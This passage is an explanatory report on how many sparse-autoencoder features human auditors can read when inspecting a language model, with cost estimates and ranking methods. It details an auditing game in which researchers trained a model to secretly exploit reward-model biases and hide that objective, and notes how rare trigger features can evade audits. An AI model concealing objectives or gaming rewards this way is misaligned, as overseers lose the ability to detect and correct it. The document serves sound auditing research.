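# Human attention as the limit on auditing a large model's internal features

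## Features, dictionaries and audits of a model's internals

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers mostly judge such a model by giving it questions and tasks and grading its answers. Since about 2023 researchers have also had tools that break a model's internal activity into parts, called features, that people can often recognise. For example, one feature responds to mentions of a particular bridge, and another to mistakes in computer code. An auditor who suspects a hidden flaw in a model can examine its features as well as its answers.

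Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and that deceptive intent may not show in the output at all. Auditing a model's internals is difficult for a different reason. The tools yield up to millions of features for one model, but a person can read only a few hundred in an audit, so the result depends heavily on which features they read.

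### Activations, neurons and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 layers and 5,120 activations per token at each layer, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the technical report on a set of interpretability tools from the company's Qwen team. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream and most often look for features there.

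It is hard to interpret a network by checking which texts make each neuron, an individual unit inside a layer, respond. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection, a property called polysemanticity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features by hand and found the neurons much harder to interpret. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, which suggests that most features did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

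The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly so. If a model assigns each concept a direction (a fixed pattern across many entries of the list), the patterns overlap a little and every neuron takes part in many of them. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large models. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and there is good evidence that some representations are not straight-line directions. An audit that searches only for directions may therefore miss some representations.

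### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from the language model, which itself stays unchanged. Write $x$ for the activations of one token at one layer. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns $x$ into a much longer list of feature values:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

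For feature $i$ the encoder multiplies the activations by a learned set of weights, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero (that is all ReLU does). The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up one learned direction per feature, each scaled by that feature's value:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

The direction $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ is the feature, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly it is present. The full set of directions is the dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises the average over many tokens of

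$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which every feature in use adds to and which $\lambda$ weights. Without the penalty, an SAE could rebuild $x$ from thousands of features at once, which would be no more useful than neurons. The penalty makes the loss lowest when the SAE uses a few features that fit the token well. It includes the length of the decoder direction because training could otherwise shrink the values, lengthen the directions to compensate, and keep the penalty near zero.

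Neither term measures whether a feature means anything to a person. That many features match recognisable ideas is an empirical finding. The features also miss some of the information in the activations. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, an average token had fewer than 300 active features, which explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured the loss by replacing activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with their SAE's reconstruction. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

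Later SAEs enforce sparsity differently. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest feature values for each token, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 models, gave each feature its own learned threshold and penalised the number of active features instead of their strength. All three methods give an auditor much the same result, a short list of active features for each token, drawn from a very large dictionary.

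### How large the dictionaries are

Researchers choose the dictionary's size. Companies have trained very large dictionaries on single layers of their own models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that turn malicious after training on bad advice, describes one for GPT-4o. The big open releases of 2025 and 2026 contain smaller dictionaries, but for every layer.

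| Model | Features in one dictionary | Layers covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 | the middle layer | Templeton and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | one layer, five-sixths of the way through | Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 million | the middle layer | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 (five sizes) | 16,000 to 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers | every layer, at three sites in each | McDougall and colleagues |
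| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (seven models) | 32,000 to 128,000 | every layer | *Qwen-Scope* |

The widest set for Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 6.3 million features across all 48 layers. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the wider of the two standard sizes gives about 49 million across the three sites in each of its 62 layers. These totals count many concepts more than once, because a concept that persists through the model tends to have a feature in layer after layer.

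Some features in a dictionary may also be dead, meaning that they never activate on a large test sample. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed at zero over 10 million tokens. About 2% of their smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving the largest with roughly 12 million live features out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues applied the same test to GPT-4 and found only 7% dead, so their dictionary of 16 million has more live features than Anthropic's of 34 million. Almost all the dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* have a negligible share of dead features. The test is awkward for auditors because a feature that responds only to something extremely rare, such as a secret trigger phrase, could also count as dead.

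Larger dictionaries include rarer concepts and also divide common ones more finely. One "San Francisco" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The model could list every London borough when asked, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion live features before it had one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Covering rarer concepts therefore gives human auditors more features to read.

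### A feature page, element by element

Auditors view a feature on a web page devoted to it. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts these pages for most of the open dictionaries. A fair example is the page for feature 1566 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The feature comes from a dictionary of 16,384 features. Its page opens with its address (model, layer, dictionary and index number), followed by four labels, each written by a different language model. One label links the feature to the Golden Gate landmark in San Francisco. The other three describe the word "Golden" in the names of awards, sports teams or other entities.

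Two columns of tokens follow, a positive one for those the feature makes more likely as the model's next word and a negative one for those it makes less likely. For feature 1566, the positive column includes fragments of computer code along with "rod", "retriever" and the Arabic word for "gate", three words that can complete a phrase beginning with "golden". The negative column has no obvious theme. Some features have a much clearer theme. On another Neuronpedia page, the ten most promoted tokens are all variants or pieces of the word "dashboard".

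The page next shows the feature's activation density, the share of tokens on which it is active, which is 0.053%. The page draws on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, so the feature would be active on about 2,500 of them.

Readers rely most on the list of top texts, the passages where the feature reached its highest values, with shading to show its strength at each token. Templeton and colleagues published such passages for the better-known Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, and all of them name the bridge. When the feature is only weakly active, though, the text may be about other bridges or other San Francisco landmarks, so the top texts make the feature look more specific than its whole range of activations would.

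A feature's page can also list the features with the closest directions, and Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, describes a box where the reader can type a sentence and immediately see whether the feature responds. Steering is a stronger check, in which the researcher raises or lowers the feature while the model runs and watches the output. When researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

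### How machines write the labels

An SAE produces numbered directions, or features, without names. To name a feature, researchers collect texts on which it is active and ask a second language model what the texts have in common. Methods differ in what the second model is given. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes giving Claude examples from across a feature's range of activation strengths. In one method on Neuronpedia, the model receives 24 tokens around each peak in activation and the ten tokens the feature most promotes.

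A language model can also grade the label. Goodfire gave a model the label and two passages, only one of which activates the feature, and scored the label by how often the model chose correctly. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each activating passage fitted the label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The research group EleutherAI describes another method, in which a language model uses the label to predict the feature's strength at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

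Machine labelling is the only practical way to name millions of features, so nobody has read most of the labels. The stored label on one Neuronpedia page, for a feature of Gemma 3 27B, is an excerpt from the labelling model's working notes, including its instructions to itself. By contrast, Wang and colleagues combined machine labels with reading by hand for the ten GPT-4o features at the centre of their study, out of 2.1 million. Experiments with human readers can test how far people can trust a label when they read it.

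### Audits, auditing games and model organisms

In a feature-level audit, an auditor looks for anything inside a model that points to behaviour its developers do not want. The auditor runs the model on a selection of texts, collects the features that were active, sorts them, and opens their pages starting from the top. If a page looks suspicious, the auditor can steer the model with that feature to see whether the behaviour changes as the label suggests.

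The presence of a feature proves little. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking and hidden backdoors in code, and warned against reading much into their existence. A model that can summarise a spy novel presumably needs some way to represent deceit. An auditor would worry more, and want to know why, if the deception feature were active while the model answered a routine question about a refund.

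Audits also differ in how much the auditor knows beforehand. Wang and colleagues described their case as relatively straightforward because they had already identified the misbehaviour, another model could detect it easily, and they could compare the model before and after a short period of training. An auditor of a new model may have no particular misbehaviour in mind, and then cannot use a test of the output to choose which features to examine.

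To measure how well auditors find flaws, researchers need a model whose flaw is already known. They make one by training the flaw in, and call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. In an auditing game, one team builds the model organism and another team, which does not know the flaw, tries to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. A red team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known biases in the reward model (the system that scores answers during training), and not to reveal that objective. Blue teams then audited the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (2026) uses models with hidden behaviours to compare auditing techniques. A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by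 accident, so results from these games are only indirect evidence of how well audits work on ordinary models.

In a game or a real audit, software can build the dictionary, compute the statistics on each page and write the labels for as many features as the developer will pay for. A label describes the text a feature responds to, but a person still has to judge whether the feature is cause for concern, which depends on what the developers intended and what the model was doing when the feature became active. With nearly 300 active features per token, a 1,000-token conversation can contain close to 300,000 activations, many of them repeat activations of the same features. Templeton and colleagues called exploring features at this scale an important open problem and said their paper did not solve it.

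## How many features a person can read

The number of features an auditor can read depends on how long each one takes, and few researchers have published timings. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed ones in *DECODE*. They built an interface for checking machine-written labels and timed three interpretability researchers as they used it. The features came from a dictionary of 16,384 for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. In about two hours each, the researchers made 138, 167 and 168 judgements. Their average time per judgement ranged from 0.47 to 1.08 minutes, depending on the person and the task.

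Many of these judgements were intermediate steps, such as comparing two similar features. The three researchers reached a final verdict on only 88, 85 and 106 features, or one every 75 to 87 seconds. Afterwards one of the paper's authors went through all 233 features that the three had covered between them, which took about eight hours, or two minutes a feature.

The task was also narrower than an audit. The readers decided whether a label fitted the texts that activated the feature and, if it did not, why. They did not have to decide whether the feature was concerning, or steer the model to find out. One minute per feature is therefore an optimistic estimate for an auditor.

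### Reading a whole dictionary

The table applies that optimistic figure to dictionaries of different sizes, with a working year of 1,800 hours.

| Features to read | Number | Hours at one minute each | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, one small dictionary | 16,384 | 273 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, widest set, all 48 layers | 6.3 million | 105,000 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest dictionary, live features only | 12 million | 200,000 | 111 |
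| GPT-4, live features only | 14.9 million | 248,000 | 138 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest dictionary, all features | 34 million | 567,000 | 315 |
| Largest Gemma 3 model, wider standard size, all layers and sites | 49 million | 817,000 | 454 |

One person could read the smallest of these dictionaries in about seven weeks. But it covers only one layer, and small dictionaries tend to lack features for rare concepts.

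A big AI company could afford to have people read the larger dictionaries, but it would struggle to find the readers. Kim and colleagues paid their experts $70 an hour, and at that rate, spending a minute on each live feature of Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would cost about $14 million. Finishing in three months would take about 440 full-time people who could understand the features. When Templeton and colleagues published the dictionary in May 2024, Anthropic's whole interpretability team had 18 members, who would have needed six years. A company would also have to repeat the work for each new model with a new dictionary.

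### What researchers have read by hand

Published samples are tiny by comparison. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a one-layer model in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a single annotator scored 412 ranges of activation strength across 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The researchers said the sample was small because the work was "labor intensive". For *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters assessed 150 features from one model and seven assessed 192 from another. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters examined 30 live features per autoencoder.

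Studies that use people mainly to check a machine's ratings often have them read even fewer features. Annotators read 40 features for *From Input to Output* (2026) and 30 for *C²R* (2026). EleutherAI had language models explain 350 of the about 131,000 features in a GPT-2 dictionary, and had a person explain 35.

Most of the researchers were asking how interpretable a typical feature is, and a hundred random features give a reasonable estimate of that. An auditor may instead need to find a handful of unusual features, and a random sample of a hundred would almost certainly contain none of them.

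There may also be a limit on how many features a person can understand together, however much time they have. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, compared methods for picking out the features behind a model's answer to a prompt. They focused on sets of 200 or fewer features, arguing that human comprehension deteriorates at 400 or more, but they did not test this on readers.

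### The odds of finding something at random

Suppose that a dictionary has $N$ features, that $K$ of them would reveal the flaw, and that an auditor opens $B$ at random. Each page has a $K/N$ chance of being relevant. The chance that every page is irrelevant is about $(1 - K/N)^B$, so the chance of opening at least one relevant page is

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^B$$

With a million features, five of them relevant, and 500 pages read, $P$ is about 0.25%, or one audit in 400. While $P$ is this small, it is close to $BK/N$, so reading twice as many pages roughly doubles the chance of success. The formula is accurate as long as the auditor reads only a small part of the dictionary. In an exact calculation, where no page comes up twice, the auditor would have to read about 129,000 pages for an even chance of finding one of the five, which would take 1.2 working years at a minute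 per page.

The result depends heavily on $K$, which an auditor does not know. If 100 of the million features were relevant, 500 random pages would include at least one of them about 5% of the time, and if 1,000 were relevant, 39% of the time. Random reading is a reasonable way to look for a flaw that affects a thousandth of the dictionary, but it is close to useless for one that affects only a few features. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises a relevant feature on opening it. If the auditor recognised only half of them, the chance of finding one would fall by about half when $P$ is small. In practice auditors do not read at random, and a ranking rule is useful to the extent that it improves on these odds.

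### Split features and near-duplicates

Larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which is known as feature splitting, and this gives a person more features to read. Researchers described it in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023, using the example of base64, a way of encoding computer files as strings of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Another of their dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

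Of the three base64 features, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the texts that activated it most strongly and found ordinary writing. An auditor who had opened only one of the three pages would have only partly understood how the model handles base64, and working out the third feature took much more investigation than a minute's reading.

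Splitting can increase $K$ along with $N$, so it does not necessarily make random reading less productive. Claude 3 Sonnet's three dictionaries have one, two and eleven "San Francisco" features, or between 0.7 and 1 per million live features in each. The chance that a random page would be about San Francisco therefore hardly changed in this one example. But from the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of pages needed to read everything on the subject rose from one to eleven, and the list of live features grew nearly twelvefold.

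Some splits between features are arbitrary. Kim and colleagues describe a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. The labels were accurate and each feature's page looked fine on its own, so a reader could notice the problem only by comparing the two. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million possible pairs, so the interface showed readers only pairs with similar directions.

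After a classifier extended each expert's judgements to the whole dictionary, the three totals for arbitrarily split features were 57, 18 and 42. These are probably undercounts. When Kim and colleagues compared the results with the author's slower pass, they found that each expert had caught only 23% to 44% of the arbitrary splits. Even if the true number is several times higher, such splits make up a small part of the dictionary, and most of the extra reading comes from meaningful splits. *C²R* proposes a training method meant to reduce splitting, which would shorten the list before anyone reads it.

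### What machine labels cost

Language models can label every feature for much less than people would charge. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured format for labels, divides the price of a label between input tokens, which contain the instructions and example texts, and output tokens, which cost more apiece but are far fewer. In July 2024 EleutherAI measured about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per label. With GPT-4o mini, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, a label costs about 0.016 cents, or about $160 for a million features. EleutherAI's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, was $3,400 per million features.

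Checking the labels costs extra. Having a model use each label to identify the passages that activate the feature added $125 or $2,540 per million features, depending on the model. Having it predict the feature's strength at every token would have added $4,700 or $96,000. For 1.5 million GPT-2 features, EleutherAI estimated that its whole process cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts at $70 an hour would charge about $1.75 million to spend a minute on each feature, roughly 200 to 1,300 times the cost of EleutherAI's process.

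More thorough methods narrow the gap:

- In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), researchers spent about $50 on 540 features, or 9 cents each. Scoring the labels took $45 of it.
- The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) proposes a label, tests it on new text and revises it four times. This cost 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini, 34 times as much as a single attempt, and the researchers projected a cost of under 13 cents with the most capable models.
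- For a model that predicts protein structures, the researchers behind *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimated that judging all 2,048 features in a dictionary would cost about $420, or 21 cents each. Ambiguous features drew long answers from the judging model, and an earlier estimate based on clearer features had put the amount of output too low by a factor of 2.2.

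Even at 13 cents a feature, labelling the 12 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would cost about $1.6 million, a ninth of the cost of paying people to read the features themselves. Someone would then have to read the labels, which would take one person 3.7 working years at two seconds each.

### Counting activations in a transcript

An auditor can avoid most of the dictionary by starting from a conversation and looking only at the features active in it. A 500-token turn with 100 active features per token still gives 50,000 activations, which would take 833 hours to review at a minute each. Because features recur, the auditor has fewer than 50,000 feature pages to open. But a feature's page does not explain why the feature was active at a particular point in the conversation, so the auditor may have to consider each activation separately.

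Anthropic's researchers have the same difficulty. In the June edition of *Circuits Updates*, the interpretability team's informal research notes, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of the features are also "boring" because they track syntax or the particular words the model used and have no bearing on safety. The team tried workarounds, including prompts designed to isolate the relevant features, but found that studying transcripts in this way "continues to be unwieldy".

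### Averaging over a turn

Der and colleagues propose training the SAE on whole turns. They take the activations $x_t$ at every token of a user's message or a model's reply and average them:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

where $|T|$ is the number of tokens in the turn. They then train an ordinary SAE to rebuild $\bar{x}$. The average is a list of the same length as the activations for one token, so the SAE's design does not change. The full paper, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), describes a test on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a dictionary of 32,768 features, about 128 of them active at a time. On a 500-token turn, an SAE that works token by token would produce about 64,000 activations, and the turn-averaged one about 128.

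Averaging should favour properties that persist through a turn, such as its topic or tone, because details that vary from token to token tend to cancel out. In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to puzzles like this. The per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, and none of those the researchers listed represented the mistake.

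For a larger comparison, they also cut the per-token results to 128 features per turn, for instance by keeping those with the highest peaks, so that both lists were the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the lists on 2,000 turns. It matched a feature list to the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with per-token features, which often name specific words in the text. Asked which list described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged one 77% of the time according to the June notes and 79.7% according to the full paper.

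The preference for turn-averaged features is less secure than those percentages suggest. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format, the judge's preference fell to chance. The results favoured turn-averaged features in three other set-ups, two of them with a smaller Claude model, but the margins varied widely. No human readers took part, so the experiment did not measure whether the shorter lists help an auditor.

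Averaging also discards information that some audits need. A concept present at only one token of a 500-token turn enters the average at a five-hundredth of its strength and may not make the list, so an auditor looking for a secret trigger phrase could easily miss it. The researchers tried to keep both kinds of information with a nested SAE, in which half the features are trained to rebuild the average and the full set is trained to rebuild each token. It rebuilt individual tokens almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but the judge preferred its lists in at most 31.5% of comparisons, compared with 87.9% for the turn-averaged SAE.

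Long conversations can still produce more features than a person would want to read. The researchers traced how a 14-turn conversation ended in repetitive nonsense, using a graph in which each node is a feature active in one turn at one of four layers. The turn-averaged graph began with 7,239 nodes. Automatic pruning reduced it to about 1,300, which would take nearly 22 hours to read at a minute each. To get a diagram a reader could follow, they worked back from the nonsense by hand, choosing the strongest connections and grouping similar features.

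## What human auditors read in blind auditing games

In the auditing game with the hidden objective, one person found the flaw after opening almost 200 features, which is feasible in a real audit. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the game in full. Anthropic researchers trained a flawed version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model and gave it to four teams of auditors, two of which used SAEs. The paper describes the steps that led each team to the answer and reports how far down various ranked lists the useful features were.

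### The planted objective

The planted objective was to exploit errors in how reward models score answers. The researchers invented 52 such errors, which they called biases. In one, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it does not belong in the dish. In others, the higher scores go to answers that give the atomic number of any chemical element or that follow any mention of a film with recommendations for similar ones.

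A language model then wrote articles, abstracts and company memos that presented the biases as real findings from an Oxford study, and the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the 52 biases. It then also exploited the five unrewarded biases more often, and sometimes exploited new ones described only in a prompt. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, as well as 47 separate habits.

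To keep the objective hidden, the researchers made one of the 52 biases a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. They also trained the model partly on prompts designed to make it confess.

The auditors had about a day for an open-ended investigation. They would then have two more days to explain one oddity the organisers pointed out, the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To win, a team had to trace the habit to the reward model biases and identify more than 90% of them.

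### Four teams with different access

Three teams received the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) and samples of its training data. The largest sample held 4.5 million pieces of text, about one in 10,000 of them from the planted documents. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts to the model and read its answers.

| Team | Access | How it found the planted documents | Hours during which someone was working | Total researcher-hours |
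|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | A feature for reward model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Odd behaviour, then a feature for reward model biases | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Prompting, then keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find them | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Timing stopped when a team discovered that the model had information about the biases. The team could then easily get the full list from the training data or by prompting the model. Teams 1 and 2 could train their SAEs before the game began.

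The hours each team spent are weak evidence of whether SAEs speed up an audit. The organisers had planned a single SAE team, but on the first morning one auditor in New York found the planted documents in 90 minutes, before most of the team in California had woken up. The organisers then put that auditor and anyone who had seen the solution into Team 1, and everyone else into Team 2. Team 1's time is therefore that of the fastest person in the original team, who was not in Team 2. Team 3, which had no SAEs, used a third of Team 2's researcher-hours.

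### Team 1: one sentence and almost 200 features

The game's instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviour. Team 1's researcher wrote sentences using that phrase, ran the model on them and looked at which features were active. The second sentence was "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors."

Every token in the sentence has its own list of active features, so the researcher had to decide which list to read. They chose the full stop at the end, sorted its features by activation strength and read from the top. After almost 200 features, they reached one that responded to text about reward model biases. The texts that activated it most strongly came from the planted documents, which answered the researcher's remaining questions.

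The researcher spent less than half a minute on each feature, even if they did nothing else for the 90 minutes. Kim and colleagues' readers took more than twice as long to judge a label, but Team 1's researcher had an easier task. They could skip any feature that looked ordinary without checking whether its label was accurate, and the planted documents were easy to spot once they appeared.

The ranking helped a great deal. If five features in a dictionary of a million were relevant, an auditor who opened 200 at random would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding any of them.

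Marks and colleagues call the full stop "a poor choice" and report that the token before it, "behaviors", would have led to the feature much sooner. An auditor who had chosen the full stop and stopped reading after 150 pages would have found nothing, and could not have known that another token in the same sentence gave a better list.

### Team 2: following one feature to the next

Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. The auditors then found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed course to exploit a bias, for example by adding a film recommendation to the end of an unrelated answer.

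From there, the auditors looked at features with similar directions in the model's activations. Many responded to sudden changes of topic or to examples of the habits. One seemed to respond most to text in brackets. The texts that activated it most strongly included training conversations with tags around a hidden scratchpad. The organisers had meant to delete these tags but missed them in 44 of about 70,000 conversations. The auditors used the tag in prompts that drew out more of the model's odd behaviour.

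Finally, they wrote a prompt listing the habits they had found, then checked which features were active on it. The eighth strongest was a feature for reward model biases.

Team 2's last list was much shorter than Team 1's, but it took 31 researcher-hours to reach. The early features gave the auditors leads to follow up by other means, including one lead that existed only because of the organisers' mistake. The last feature led directly to the answer. The paper leaves out dead ends, so it doesn't show how many irrelevant features Team 2 opened.

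### The teams that read no features

Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's answers and let the model continue, a common way to get a model to discuss things it otherwise avoids. Among hundreds of results, the auditors noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. They planned to search the training data for those terms, but first found a planted document by accident. They had searched for two invented people whose names they had seen in the data, and the language model that wrote the planted documents had reused one of the names.

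Team 4 came close. When the team asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, or tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the model's average answer was 8.5 out of 10. But the team could not inspect the training data to rule out the simpler explanation that someone had trained each habit into the model directly. It identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

The teams spent some of their effort on harmless oddities. Two teams investigated why the model behaved as if the year were 2025, a side effect of the dates in the planted documents. Others searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model kept adding to its answers.

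### How far down the list the relevant features were

After the game, the researchers measured how many features an auditor would have to read under different ranking rules. They used a new SAE with one million features for the model's middle layer. They had trained it only on the largest sample of text, which included the planted documents, because they found that this produced better features for the biases than the data mixture used during the game. The ranks therefore come from a somewhat better tool than the auditors had.

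The simplest rule sorts features by their strength at one token, as Team 1 did. Another adds up each feature's strength over every token $t$ of the text:

$$s_i = \sum_t f_i(x_t)$$

The researchers also ranked features by steering. Take a prompt $P$ and some words $C$ that show the odd behaviour, such as "a bit of chocolate" in an omelette recipe. The steering effect of a feature $f$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}_\alpha = \log p\big(C \mid P,\ f \to (1+\alpha)f\big) - \log p\big(C \mid P,\ f \to (1-\alpha)f\big)$$

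where $p$ is the probability that the model writes $C$, and the arrow means that the researchers replace the feature's value with a new one. With $\alpha = 1$, they compare doubling the feature with switching it off. With $\alpha = 4$, they compare five times its value with minus three times its value.

A feature that promotes the odd words should have a positive steering effect. But for some biases, the relevant features had strongly negative effects. The researchers could not explain this, so they made a second set of rankings that ignored the sign.

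In the table, a dash means no relevant feature was in the top 100. The first two rows give the rank of one particular feature, and the others give the best rank of any relevant feature.

| Text the model processed | Strength at one token | Strength summed over tokens | Steering effect, α = 1 | Steering effect, α = 4 | Steering effect ignoring sign, α = 1 | Steering effect ignoring sign, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
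| Team 1's sentence | 6 | 37 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| "The assistant has some weird behaviors" | 7 | 11 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Answer about wedding rings that adds gold's atomic number | 13 | 18 | 63 | – | – | 63 |
| Omelette recipe with chocolate | 20 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Portuguese answer with an exclamation mark | – | 40 | – | – | – | 16 |
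| Poem that ends with a verse about itself | – | 51 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Spanish story full of colour words | – | 62 | – | 17 | – | 30 |
| Chinese answer that compliments the user | – | 27 | – | – | 3 | 3 |

Summing over tokens was the more dependable of the two strength-based rules. It put a relevant feature in the top 62 for all eight texts, so an auditor reading a page a minute would have reached one within about an hour. Ranking at a single token did better on the two general sentences, but put no relevant feature in the top 100 for four of the six examples of odd behaviour.

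Summing also worked for the last three behaviours in the table, which are among the five that training never rewarded. The model had learned about those biases only from documents, yet features for them were still active when its answers showed the behaviour.

Ranking by steering effect, with $\alpha = 4$ and the sign ignored, gave a median rank of 12 for the six examples, compared with about 34 for summed strength. But the researchers chose these settings after seeing which ones worked, and warned that the settings might not transfer to other cases. The method also requires an example of the behaviour, which an auditor may not have.

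None of the ranks reflect how hard it is to recognise a relevant feature, because the researchers already knew which features to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have to read 61 irrelevant pages about the Spanish story and then notice that the next one was relevant.

### Reading the features active at the start of every answer

One method did not depend on suspicious behaviour. Marks and colleagues thought the model might store information about its own character at the special marker that opens each of its turns in a chat. They ran the model on 100 ordinary questions and kept the features that were active at that marker more than 90% of the time. Of the million features, 83 passed, and two of those were for reward model biases. At a minute each, an auditor could read all 83 in under an hour and a half.

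The result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers came up with the idea after noticing that a relevant feature was often active at the marker. It also depended on the threshold, since the two features were active 96% and 91% of the time and a cut-off of 95% would have left only one.

A later experiment gives the method some independent support. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used a public SAE from Goodfire that had not been trained on the planted documents, summed each feature's strength at the marker across many conversations, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One feature was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was quoting a country's population, adding a needless decimal place or urging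 the user to vote. That feature also responded to the planted documents.

In the original Llama model, however, that feature responds mostly to text about chemistry and technology. An auditor reading a page built from the original model's activations would have had little reason to suspect it. The researchers understood the feature's role only after looking at where it was active in the flawed model's conversations, and they already knew what the biases were. They did not run a game with human auditors, and said they were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

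### Whether a text search would have worked as well

Team 1's success at first looked like evidence that SAEs can expose information a model is hiding. The researchers then tried semantic search, a simpler method that doesn't use the model under audit. A small language model converts a query and each document into lists of numbers, and the documents are ranked by how similar their lists are to the query's, which measures how close they are in meaning.

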